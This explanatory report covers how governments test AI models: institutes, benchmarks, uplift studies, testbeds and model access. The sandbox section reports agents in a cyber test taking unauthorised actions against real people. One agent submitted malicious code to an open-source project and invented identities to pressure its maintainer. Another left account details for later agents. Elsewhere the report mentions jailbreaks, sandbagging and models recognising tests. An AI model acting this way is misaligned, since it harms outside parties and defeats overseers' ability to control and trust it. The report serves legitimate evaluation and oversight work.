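# Government testing of AI systems: shared testbeds, exchange between agencies, and credible results

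## What governments test in AI systems and which bodies do it

Governments test AI models, or have others test them, to measure what the models can do, how they behave and what harm they could help someone cause. Most of this testing covers large language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots and coding agents. The United Kingdom opened the first national institute for this work in November 2023. Two years later, its staff had studied more than 30 frontier systems (the most capable models of their day), according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The United States has a counterpart inside its standards body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the European Union and several Asian countries also have testing bodies. The British and American institutes, which are not regulators, mostly test by agreement with the companies.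 How much they learn depends a good deal on the kind of test they run.

### The main kinds of test

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model or system can do, how it behaves, or what harm it could enable. A system is a model together with the software, tools and safeguards around it. Developers often use "evals" to mean only automated question sets. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a methods paper, objects to this usage because a model can pass its "evals" even if no one has measured its effect on people.

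Those automated question sets are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Every model answers the same questions, so the scores are easy to produce and compare. DualChem is a recent government-backed example. Scale AI, a company that builds tests and training data, developed it under a research agreement with the US centre, NIST's AI testing body. It consists of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 frontier models and found that they were generally right about half the time, and the best about 67% of the time, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The models also answered most of the questions they had flagged as potentially dual-use. These scores do not measure whether a person using the model would get further in a laboratory. The draft guide that accompanies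 NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* recommends benchmarks particularly for testers who are short of time, expertise or money, and acknowledges that benchmarks cannot meet every objective.

In red teaming, people or programs actively try to make a system fail or cause harm. Specialists at the UK AI Security Institute write "jailbreaks", inputs that get a model past its safeguards. They have found jailbreaks for every system they have tested, though of two models released six months apart, one took 40 times as much expert effort to break as the other. Red teaming is good at finding the worst case, but failing to find a flaw proves little about whether a system is safe. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues that exercises stop too early, ending once harmful text appears, and that red teams rarely check what the same person could have managed with an ordinary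 web search.

An uplift study supplies that comparison by measuring how much better people perform a task with an AI model than without it, usually by assigning them at random to one condition or the other. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices work in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. All of them had the internet, and about half also had the leading models of the time with their safety classifiers off. The tasks together modelled the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core steps, compared with five of the 76 without it, too few to show much about AI's effect on completion. A pooled analysis afterwards estimated a gain of about 1.4-fold on a typical task, with a credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent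 with anything from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling.

The UK AI Security Institute found a much stronger effect on a different task, writing a protocol for recovering a virus. Non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible protocol, compared with those who had only the internet. Writing a workable plan and carrying it out in the lab are different skills, so an assessment of biological risk needs evidence on both.

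The problem with uplift studies is that they are slow. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot with employees of the US government's Los Alamos National Laboratory that took months to plan and run. Hong and colleagues published six months after their last session, when newer models were already out. Uplift studies also have no settled official method. The US centre issued a first draft guide only on 24 November 2026, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on it until February 2027.

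Tests of a system in use examine the product with its interface, tools and ordinary users, often after release. For example, the UK AI Security Institute found that people increasingly entrust AI agents with high-stakes actions such as transferring assets. Laboratory tests miss this kind of behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites error-prone models that scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable ones, and infers that some harms surface only in deployment.

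Results on all of these tests depend partly on elicitation, which is the prompts, tools, computing budget and other effort that testers put into getting a model's best performance. On a public software-engineering benchmark, the UK AI Security Institute found that in late 2024 the best outside "scaffolds" (software that lets a model use tools and break up a task) raised the average success rate by almost 40% over the best minimally equipped model. A low score may therefore reflect a weak model or poor elicitation, and the institute accepts that it may generally underestimate what models can do. Models can also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Up to late 2025, the institute had seen models do this when told to, but had no evidence of them attempting it spontaneously.

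Pre-deployment testing takes place before a model's public release, when the developer can still fix or delay the model. But testers cannot foresee every way the public will use it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of harmful requests that got past a model's safety training once someone rephrased them in the past tense.

### Three purposes

Governments test AI to decide what their own agencies may buy and use, to identify national security risks, and to inform the public or enforce the law. These purposes call for different tests and different amounts of disclosure.

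An agency that wants to buy an AI product needs to know how well it will do the agency's own everyday work, and a general score is not much help with that. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) starts from the observation that requirements and methods vary with the application, and ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes the draft as a way for organisations to build their own assessments. NIST's recent updates also include a memorandum between the US centre and the General Services Administration, the federal government's central buyer, to support evaluation at the procurement stage for USAi, a platform that gives agencies access to AI models. This kind of testing can be fairly open, because bidders need to know the criteria and other agencies benefit from seeing the results, though the exact questions may stay hidden until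 the test is over.

National security testing examines how far a determined person, or the model acting alone, could get towards a weapon or a break-in, and average performance matters little. This requires heavy elicitation, expert red teaming, uplift studies, and staff who know how real attacks work. NIST still lists as an open question how testers should separate best- or worst-case performance from average reliability. Openness is risky here, since a published set of hard questions about pathogens would help people who want to cause harm. The UK AI Security Institute withholds the details of its high-risk tasks. Its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* acknowledges that until December 2025 it had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 made part of this work classified in 2026.

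Informing the public requires publishing the results. The British government published its trends report to "cut through hype and misinformation", according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). Enforcing a law, such as the European Union's AI Act, requires more. A company facing a penalty will contest the test, so the regulator needs a method that it can defend and that another laboratory can repeat. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* proposes a series of steps in which researchers disclose what they did, share their materials, and have an independent party verify them, before others repeat the work. Each step allows a study to support stronger claims. Even a good test can support only weak claims to outsiders if it is kept secret.

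Britain has compromised by publishing scores and trends while keeping the dangerous tasks private. Readers can see the results but cannot rerun the tests. This is probably the right compromise for tests involving pathogens and a poor one for tests such as whether a benefits chatbot gives correct advice.

### Why governments do not simply use developers' results

Developers test their own models extensively and publish much of what they find, but they have a conflict of interest. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", given how that has gone in other industries. It adds that public information rarely includes the precise conditions of a test or shows whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. Outside testing only partly solves these problems, because developers can influence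 the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information. Government testing under voluntary agreements has the same weakness.

Leaked questions are another problem. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that models learn widely distributed tests and "overfit" to them, so a government needs material that the models have never seen. Scale has a commercial interest in this claim because it builds such tests, but the problem is real. The methods paper's glossary lists such contamination among the standing weaknesses of benchmarks.

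Developers' results are hard to compare, even when they are honest, because companies can use the same term for different quantities. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* found that Anthropic used "uplift" to mean help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, without defining how to measure it, whereas OpenAI, which rarely used the word, meant the improvement of one model version over another.

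Some information is available only to governments, or only they will bother to gather it. Weapons laboratories and intelligence agencies hold knowledge that companies mostly lack. A foreign developer may have no obligation to give a government information, which is one reason the US centre has run its own tests of Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

Government testing has drawbacks. Brundage and colleagues want private auditors partly so that nobody has to rely entirely on the state for expertise, capacity and speed. Governments also have their own interests. The US centre's tasks include assessing American and "adversary" systems and ensuring American dominance of international standards.

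### How the institutes began, and what the new names changed

Britain and the United States both set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023. PubKGroup's *Commerce Rebrands Its AI Safety Institute* describes the American institute's job as defining the risks of AI and offering guidance on reducing them. The institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI; the EA Crux Project's wiki entry *US AI Safety Institute* gives the date as August 2024. Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada created institutes during 2024.

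That November the American institute launched a task force called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) to bring other agencies into its work. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members as the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. The same month, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco.

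In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. Its work still covered a wide range of subjects, and its December 2025 trends report included political persuasion and people's emotional reliance on chatbots.

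The United States renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) had described an early draft that kept "safety" in the name and left the responsibilities largely unchanged. NIST (2025) announced that CAISI would stay inside NIST and act as industry's main point of contact in government for testing. Its tasks now included guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology, as ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reported. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had already promised of AI models that "we're not going to regulate it".

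The purpose shifted towards serving industry and competing with foreign rivals, but national security testing continued and grew in one respect, with participants from more than ten agencies in TRAINS by May 2026. The international network also changed its name in late 2025, to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name describes a commitment to measurement methods without implying a particular view of the danger.

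CAISI was most recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), for reasons unrelated to testing. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of 29 September, made "super intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI in official documents (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The president's science adviser was given 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*), and existing legal definitions remained in place for the time being (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*).

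The center's mandate barely changed. The task list in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is nearly a copy of the 2025 list, with "SI" in place of "AI". One of the few differences is that the 2025 list, which SSTI reproduced, named NIST's Information Technology Laboratory as a partner on voluntary standards, while the new list names only "NIST staff".

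Elsewhere, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability, so readers could misunderstand an American guide to "SI-driven uplift", which is about the AI models that people already use. Even in Washington, some agencies were still writing "AI" in early December, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026).

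### The bodies that matter most

- The US centre: NIST's AI testing body (AI Safety Institute, then CAISI, now CAISSI), which leads unclassified national security evaluations.
- TRAINS: the task force, with the US centre in the chair, through which other federal agencies join in that testing.
- The National Security Agency and the Department of Energy's national laboratories: TRAINS members with expertise in cyber operations and weapons.
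- The General Services Administration: the central buyer for US agencies, and the US centre's partner in testing at the procurement stage.
- The UK institute: the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models and their safeguards and publishes part of what it finds.
- The international network: the group in which national institutes work out shared methods and run joint tests.
- The European AI Office: the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.
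- The institutes of Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Canada: national bodies that take part in the international network.

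## How a government testbed is built and run

A testbed is a standing set of computing resources, tasks, software and procedures that a government can use to run the same tests on many AI systems. Outsiders mostly see the scores, but much of the engineering goes into providing a place to run untrusted code, a record of every request to a developer's servers, and the hardware to host very large models. The UK institute (AISI) published parts of its own setup in June 2026 in a guide called the Engineering Playbook. When announcing it, AISI complained that testers rarely document this work and that each team starts from scratch.

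### The model connection

Testers usually reach a model through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. They send a prompt and settings, such as the model version, the tools the model may use and the amount of computing it may use, and get back the model's output. The UK institute puts its own software layer between its researchers and the developers' servers so that it can audit the requests and control the cost. Testers can also run open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, on their own machines, though the largest ones need something close to a supercomputer.

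The most common failure here is testing the wrong version of a model. A developer may update the model halfway through a test, or the tested version may have different safeguards from the one customers use. The UK institute has developers' misuse filters switched off for its cyber tests. That makes sense for measuring the most a model can do, but the results will overstate what an ordinary customer could get from it.

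Test questions are harder to keep secret when testers use an API, because every question goes to the developer's servers. Whether the developer keeps the questions depends on the access agreement. A testbed can avoid this problem by hosting the model itself, but few developers of closed models will hand over their weights.

### Isolated computing

An agent is a model that works through many steps using tools, often by writing and running code. Testers can't know in advance what that code will do, so they run it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits the agent's access to outside systems and data. The sandbox runs the agent's commands and returns a record of their effects. AISI has published a sandboxing toolkit because these commands come directly from the system being tested.

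In July 2026 the UK institute's sandbox protected the institute but not outsiders. Staff were comparing a new cyber range (a simulated network for agents to attack) with an existing one, in 122 runs across seven models. They had left internet access open so that the agents could download tools. In ten of the runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public open-source project and then invented identities to press a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

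The sandbox already had an internet connection, so the agents didn't need to break out, and none tried. Staff had no system for watching the evaluation live. The institute's general security monitoring picked up suspicious traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff shut down every run within an hour.

The incident also made some of the runs unreliable as measurements. In some of these, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond the intended scope. This doesn't fully explain what happened, because some agents with correct instructions also went beyond it. One agent left public messages explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Runs linked in this way are not independent trials, so a success rate that includes them is hard to interpret.

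The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened control of internet access, introduced live monitoring, and reviewed how it designs evaluations. By 1 October it could resume most of its testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Each restriction on internet access makes a test safer, but it may also make the agent look weaker than it would be in the hands of a real attacker, who has the whole internet.

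### Tasks and held-out data: NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

To make a task, experts need a problem, the material the model will see, and an answer or scoring rule they trust. Each of these can be wrong, but the best-known failure is contamination by leaked questions. The usual remedy is a held-out test, which testers keep from developers.

NIST built its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) around that remedy and launched it in July 2026. The platform belongs to NIST's Technology Test and Evaluation Division and is separate from the US centre. Outside data providers submit an original dataset that others cannot obtain and a task to perform on it. Outside model providers submit models, which NIST runs on the hidden data. NIST (2026) describes itself as a neutral third party. A laboratory with an unusual dataset learns how leading models handle its problem without building a testbed, and developers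 see how their models compare on material that none of the models has trained on.

The platform opened with three tasks, and NIST's *AITE Overview* gives their size and scoring. In each task, the model receives text and an image and replies in text.

| Task | Why it matters | Trials | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dot control | Experts tune these tiny electronic devices largely by intuition and trial and error | 641 | Mean squared error |
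| Human genome variant curation | Laboratories use curated variants to check sequencing technology and clinical tests | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Public safety event recognition | People struggle to watch many image feeds at once | 3,000 | Detection cost function |

Mean squared error is the average of the squared gaps between the model's numbers and the true ones, so one large miss counts for more than several small ones. The detection cost function is for rare events, where plain accuracy misleads. If one image in a thousand shows an emergency, a model that never raises the alarm is right 99.9% of the time and useless. In its usual form the function is

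cost = C_miss × P_miss × p + C_false × P_false × (1 − p)

where P_miss is the share of real events that the model misses, P_false is the share of ordinary images on which it raises a false alarm, p is how common real events are, and the two C terms are the costs of each kind of error. Someone has to choose those costs. A fire service and a shopping centre might reasonably choose differently, and the ranking of models could change with them.

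AITE is still very small. At launch it had results from one model, an open-source system from autumn 2025 that NIST lists as "Example Model 1". The evaluation period was due to begin in August, and the first of four planned phases admits very few further models and tests. NIST eventually wants hundreds of tasks, full automation, and security good enough for sensitive data from agencies' own operations. NIST already promises in its *FAQs* to protect all submissions as "controlled unclassified information", the US category for sensitive material that is not classified. An agency with medical or police records would probably want to see the planned security working before contributing them.

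Hidden data also has drawbacks. Outside researchers can't check the answers for mistakes, so NIST's quality control matters more than it would for a public benchmark. Even if nobody leaks the data, the test can become less reliable, because a developer who enters many versions of a model and keeps whichever scores best is gradually fitting the model to the test. Limiting repeat entries and keeping fresh questions in reserve both slow this down. A company that supplied a dataset could also gain an advantage by entering a model, unless the participation rules prevent it.

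### The software that runs the tests: Inspect

Test software takes a task, a model and the settings, presents the task to the model, passes the model's tool calls to the sandbox, and saves a log. Small bugs in this software, such as a time limit that is too short or a tool that returns garbled text, can greatly lower a model's score for reasons unrelated to its ability.

The UK institute released its own testing software, Inspect, as open source in May 2024. AISI's *Open sourcing our testing framework Inspect* lists its original functions: prompt engineering, tool use, multi-turn conversations, and using one AI model to score another's answers. A companion collection now holds more than 200 ready-made evaluations, and more than 240 people have contributed to the main code.

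The clearest account of why others adopted Inspect comes from Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour and was then a non-profit. Apollo had run tens of thousands of test samples on its own software, but switched to Inspect after a three-month trial. *Apollo Is Adopting Inspect* (2024) describes how painful it had been to convert tests into whatever format a partner used, and Apollo's hope that testers will settle on Inspect as the common standard. METR, a non-profit that measures how well models perform long tasks, has built its own cloud platform on top of Inspect. AISI reports that other government institutions use Inspect too, but doesn't name them.

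This is good evidence that Inspect is useful, and some evidence that government money achieves more when spent on shared tools than on one agency's private system. It is weaker evidence about the quality of the results. Two institutes that use Inspect can still choose different prompts, computing budgets and judges. The ready-made evaluations are mostly public benchmarks, so a developer could have trained a model on them. Institutes that share software also share its bugs, although open code gives many more people the chance to find them.

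The playbook extends the same approach to the rest of the testbed, and the institute intends other organisations to use it as a plan for their own testbeds. The institute presented it to the international network at a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

### Scoring, analysis and the report

Scoring turns the model's output into numbers. This is easy when the answer is a number or one choice from a list, as in much of AITE. Scoring free text requires either expert readers, who are slow and expensive, or an automated judge, which makes errors.

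Analysis is working out what the score means, and agents have made it much harder. A long run can produce hundreds of pages of messages, commands and error reports. An analyst has to find out whether the agent failed because the task was too hard or because, say, a file was missing. AI models can help read these transcripts, but AISI's *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) warns that their judgements can be wrong or misleading. It adds that using them leaves the analyst a lot of freedom, because the same transcript might support a different conclusion with a different prompt or judge.

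Transect, an open-source package from the UK institute, lays out an entire run on a timeline and labels each stretch of work. Analysts define their categories in a reusable file, and reviewers can trace every label back to the passage it is based on. Pilditch and colleagues tried it on a test of AI research ability that had generated almost 13 million tokens (the word fragments that models process). They found that the agents had spent their effort on operational tasks and writing up the manuscript, with little sign of sustained work on forming hypotheses, which a score for the finished paper could easily have hidden.

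Test conditions are most easily lost when results are reported. For AITE, NIST plans a public leaderboard that gives the dataset, task, model, metric, score and uncertainty for each entry, along with summary reports at least once a year. That is a decent minimum for simple tasks, but a report on an agent would also need to give the tools, the computing budget and the state of the safeguards. NIST cautions against expecting AITE scores to carry over to new data or tasks while AITE has so few datasets and tasks. Readers of leaderboards tend to expect this anyway, even when the fine print warns against it.

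### DualChem, and the contractor's position

Governments often lack the staff to write specialised tests, but they can get that expertise through a partnership, as the US did for DualChem. Scale AI and the US centre signed their research agreement in February 2025. Scale's Max Fenkell told FedScoop that the company asked which area of national security to begin with, and that the government chose chemistry. Experts from the US centre and elsewhere in government advised on the scope and the question categories. Chemists working with Scale then wrote the 600 questions, which cover topics such as molecular design, synthesis and purification, and reviewers with PhD-level expertise checked them.

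The models' average score of about 50% and best score of about 67% are hard to interpret without a human comparison. *Introducing DualChem*, by Scale's research lead, Sehwag (2026), reports that people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% unaided and about 48% with an AI model. The model helped them substantially, but if the questions were comparable, they still did no better than the average model alone and much worse than the best, possibly because they didn't always know when to trust the model. With 600 questions, sampling error alone is about four percentage points either way, so small differences between the top models mean little.

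The models answered most of the questions they had flagged as dual-use, which isn't a failure on its own. The questions are ambiguous by design, most people who ask such things are presumably honest, and a model that refused them all would be useless to chemists. Ideally, though, models would refuse more often when the risk is high and the benefit low, and Sehwag told FedScoop that the team did not see this pattern. The models' severity ratings for the scenarios also agreed only weakly with the experts'. These results suggest that the models can detect a sensitive topic but can't assess how dangerous a particular request is. Sehwag concludes that refusals alone may be an inadequate safeguard for such cases, which seems right. A developer would also need to consider who is asking and what else they have asked.

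Scale sells testing to companies as well as governments, and Meta, which develops its own frontier models, bought 49% of Scale in June 2025. A contractor with such ties could test a client's or owner's models too leniently. It could also exaggerate a danger that it is offering to measure. Fenkell told FedScoop that Scale "could easily go build this over and over again" in other fields. People who know the hidden questions could also go on to prepare training data for a developer, which would defeat the purpose of keeping the questions hidden. Nothing public suggests that any of this happened with DualChem.

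The arrangement included some protection, since the government chose the field and helped set the categories, and Fenkell says that government must analyse the results and make policy itself. But Scale's people wrote the questions, ran the models and announced the findings. The protection would be stronger if the contractor delivered the questions and a government team ran them, roughly as AITE does with its data providers. Contracts could also bar the question writers from working on developers' training data for a time.

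### Tests that models outgrow

A benchmark stops being useful once every good model gets nearly everything right. Testers call this saturation, and it can set in within months. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, looked for it using item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. From the pattern of right and wrong answers, the method estimates both how able each model is and how hard each question is. In a common version, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

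P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. When θ is far above b for every current model, P is close to 1 for all of them and the question reveals nothing about which is better.

Ellison and colleagues found that many biology tasks had reached this point. A harder subset still separated the models, and recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that they think bear on real-world risk. An overall average can hide such gains. If every model can answer 80 of 100 questions easily, and a new model solves 15 of the 20 hard ones where its predecessor solved 5, the average rises only from 85% to 95%, even though the score on the hard questions has tripled.

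NIST plans to add harder tasks to all three AITE tests as models improve, but changing a test breaks the comparison with older models. To preserve it, testers can keep some old questions alongside the new ones, or rerun old models on the new tasks if those models are still available. The best score on DualChem is 67%, which leaves some room for improvement. How long that lasts depends partly on how many of the remaining questions are hard and how many have debatable answers.

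### Laboratory tasks and real use

A difficult test isn't necessarily a relevant one, as two biology studies illustrate. In *LLM novice uplift on dual use in silico biology tasks* (2026), novices tackled biology problems at a computer, some for up to 13 hours. Those with AI models were 4.16 times more accurate than those without. On three of the four benchmarks with an expert comparison, they also beat experts who had only the internet. The trial by Hong and colleagues, run in a real laboratory, found no such effect on task completion. The closest it came to a clear gain was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% with the internet alone, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

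The two studies used different tasks, and probably different models and participants, so the gap doesn't measure how much harder laboratory work is. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, recommends starting from a specific threat. The tester would ask who the actor is, what tools that person already has, which obstacle the model removes, and how much faster or easier the harm then becomes. DualChem's comparison of chemists with and without AI answers a little of this. It measures the change in their accuracy on questions, but not whether wrong answers had been stopping anyone from causing harm.

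For everyday uses, NIST's draft TEVV-Athlon framework, which ANSI describes as a four-stage method, also ties tests to a purpose. The framework provides only a method, so each organisation still needs somewhere to run the tests.

### Sector testbeds

Sector testbeds are meant to let people try AI products under the conditions of a particular industry, for example on a farm, in a hospital ward or on a stretch of road. The tests include everyday difficulties such as bad lighting and hurried staff.

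In the United States, most government testbeds are still proposals. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025, reproduced in the AGORA document collection as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), recommends that the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation invest in testbeds for "piloting AI systems in secure, real-world settings", in areas such as agriculture, transportation and healthcare delivery. It sets no budget or deadline for them. The plan also intends the testbeds to help researchers build prototypes and bring them to market. That aim can conflict with strict testing, since a facility whose success depends on product launches has a reason to be lenient.

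The TEST AI Act would go further by writing testbeds into law. Senator Ben Ray Luján introduced the bill on 7 May 2025. It went to the Senate commerce committee the same day and had moved no further by December 2025. The bill would require NIST and the Department of Energy to run a pilot programme to measure the reliability, privacy, security and bias of AI systems, especially those that federal agencies use. According to the summary on congress.wiki (2025), the two agencies would have 180 days to sign an agreement and two years to set up testbeds. A working group from government, universities and industry would help decide what to measure, and the resulting strategy would be public.

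The bill's focus on government use would fill a gap. AITE's three tasks are useful to scientists and emergency services, but a benefits office would learn very little from them about a system for processing claims. AI changes a lot in two years, however, so the testbeds would have to stay useful after the models Congress had in mind have been replaced. That favours investing in things that go out of date slowly, such as realistic case files and trained assessors, over any particular set of questions.

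The European Union has made more progress on physical facilities. Since 2023 the European Commission and member states have jointly funded "testing and experimentation facilities" for agriculture and food, healthcare, manufacturing, and smart cities. Companies can test products there, such as a weeding robot or a diagnostic tool, under realistic conditions before putting them on the market. The facilities mainly serve companies with nearly finished products, so they complement frontier model testing but can't replace it.

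### Testbeds and regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox is a legal arrangement in which a regulator allows a company to develop or try out a product under supervision for a limited time, often with guidance on how the law applies and sometimes with relief from certain penalties. It is unrelated to the computing sandboxes that confine agents. A testbed is a place and a method for measuring things, so it does not need this kind of permission from a regulator.

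Suppose a tool ranks emergency patients by urgency. In a testbed, assessors might run it on thousands of past cases and count how often it ranked a critical patient too low. In a regulatory sandbox, the health regulator might let two hospitals use it on actual patients, with a doctor checking every decision. The testbed yields an error rate that can be compared with those of other tools. The sandbox shows how staff and patients respond and helps the regulator judge whether the existing rules make sense. However, two hospitals that chose to take part are a poor basis for estimating a general error rate.

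Alongside its testbeds, the American plan separately recommends regulatory sandboxes or "AI Centers of Excellence", where companies and researchers could deploy AI tools quickly if they agreed to share data and results openly. Agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration and the Securities and Exchange Commission would enable them, with support from NIST's evaluation work. The EU's AI Act requires member states to set up sandboxes. A company that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith does not face administrative fines under the Act, but it remains liable for any damage it causes to others. Taking part therefore does not prove that a product is safe, and a company that advertised it as proof would be misusing the scheme.

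## How government testers get access to models

A testbed is useful only if testers have a model to run on it, and the developer of a closed model controls who can access it. The US centre and the UK institute both get access through agreements with developers. The European Union has had the legal power to demand access since August 2026, but in the first four months it announced only requests for information. With either route, what testers can learn depends on the kind of access they get.

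### Levels of access

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three aspects of access: what testers can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. Testers with black-box access can only send prompts and read the output. With white-box access they can also inspect and change the model's internals, and grey-box access falls in between.

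| Access | What testers can learn | What they can't learn |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | What an ordinary customer can get, and whether the safeguards stop simple misuse | Anything before release, or what the model could do if the safeguards failed |
| Version with safeguards reduced or removed | What someone who got past the safeguards could obtain | How hard it is to get past them |
| Reasoning text | Whether a low score came from a refusal, a mistake or a lack of effort | Whatever the text omits or misdescribes |
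| Weights and other internals | Whether the model has abilities that prompting doesn't bring out | How the finished product behaves with its tools and users |
| Information about training | Where to aim the tests, and whether the model trained on the questions | What the model actually does |

When a model on the public interface refuses to help with a nerve agent, the tester can't tell whether it could have helped. Limits on how many requests a customer can send may also leave too few results for reliable statistics. To get around refusals, developers can switch off their classifiers, the separate programs that block dangerous prompts and answers. They can also supply a "helpful-only" version of the model, which was never trained to refuse. A tester who compares the helpful-only and ordinary versions can estimate how much difference the safeguards make.

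A tester who can only sample a model's answers can miss rare behaviour, even in a helpful-only model. If a model gives a dangerous answer with probability p, the chance that n independent attempts all miss it is (1 − p)^n. For a probability of 2% and 100 attempts, this is about 13%. Grey-box access can include log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each possible next token. A tester can use these to calculate the probability of a particular answer without having to sample it. But each calculation covers only one exact wording, and most dangerous answers can be worded in many ways.

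Many models write reasoning text before they answer, and it can show that a model misread the question or recognised that it was being tested. Charnock and colleagues mention Apollo Research's worry that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have had low deception rates because it recognised it was being tested. But reasoning text isn't a dependable record of how the model reached its answer, so a transcript with no sign of these problems is fairly weak evidence of good behaviour.

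With access to the weights, testers can retrain the model on a small set of examples to see whether a missing skill appears, or alter its internal activity while it runs. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which such methods uncovered dangerous abilities that prompting had missed. Testers must interpret the results carefully, because heavy retraining may teach the model a skill it didn't have. They can do all of this without their own copy of the weights if the developer offers the tools through an API or lets them work on site.

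Information about how a model was trained helps testers interpret its results. A low score in virology is more reassuring if the developer filtered virology papers out of the training data than if nobody knows why the score is low. But this information comes from the developer, and testers often can't check it. OpenAI once told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, which is limited assurance but still useful.

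The length of testers' access matters as much as its depth. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside testers of two Claude models in 2025 had about a week. The UK institute was among those testing one of the models. A week is enough to run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but usually not enough to design new tests or repeat the ones that failed. Longer testing can delay a release, and the developer may change the model so much in the meantime that the results no longer describe the product.

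Developers have some good reasons to limit testers' access to their models. Log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, methods for beating safeguards could leak, and testers who work with several companies may carry know-how from one to another. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had only black-box access through an API. A small number of government institutes had tried deeper access, including to reasoning text and internal documents, but grey-box and white-box access remained very limited.

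### The US centre's agreements

Agreements with the US centre are voluntary. The first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, provided for access to major new models before and after their release. The centre added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the centre had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan. It doesn't name those partners, but the frontier developers with previously announced agreements were Anthropic and OpenAI. One stated purpose of the agreements is now to help the government clearly understand international AI competition.

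Under an agreement, the developer gives the centre a model, often before its public release and frequently with safeguards reduced or removed. The centre's staff test it for capabilities relevant to national security. Evaluators from other agencies regularly give feedback through TRAINS. The developer decides what to change in response, and NIST calls the resulting improvements voluntary. The centre can test the model again after release.

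NIST says only that the agreements support testing in classified environments, but Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reports that the models will be tested there. Questions that draw on classified knowledge about weapons can't be sent to an ordinary commercial server, so the model presumably has to run on machines that the government has approved. For a closed model, that could mean the developer installing it on those machines, which is a much bigger step than giving testers access through an API.

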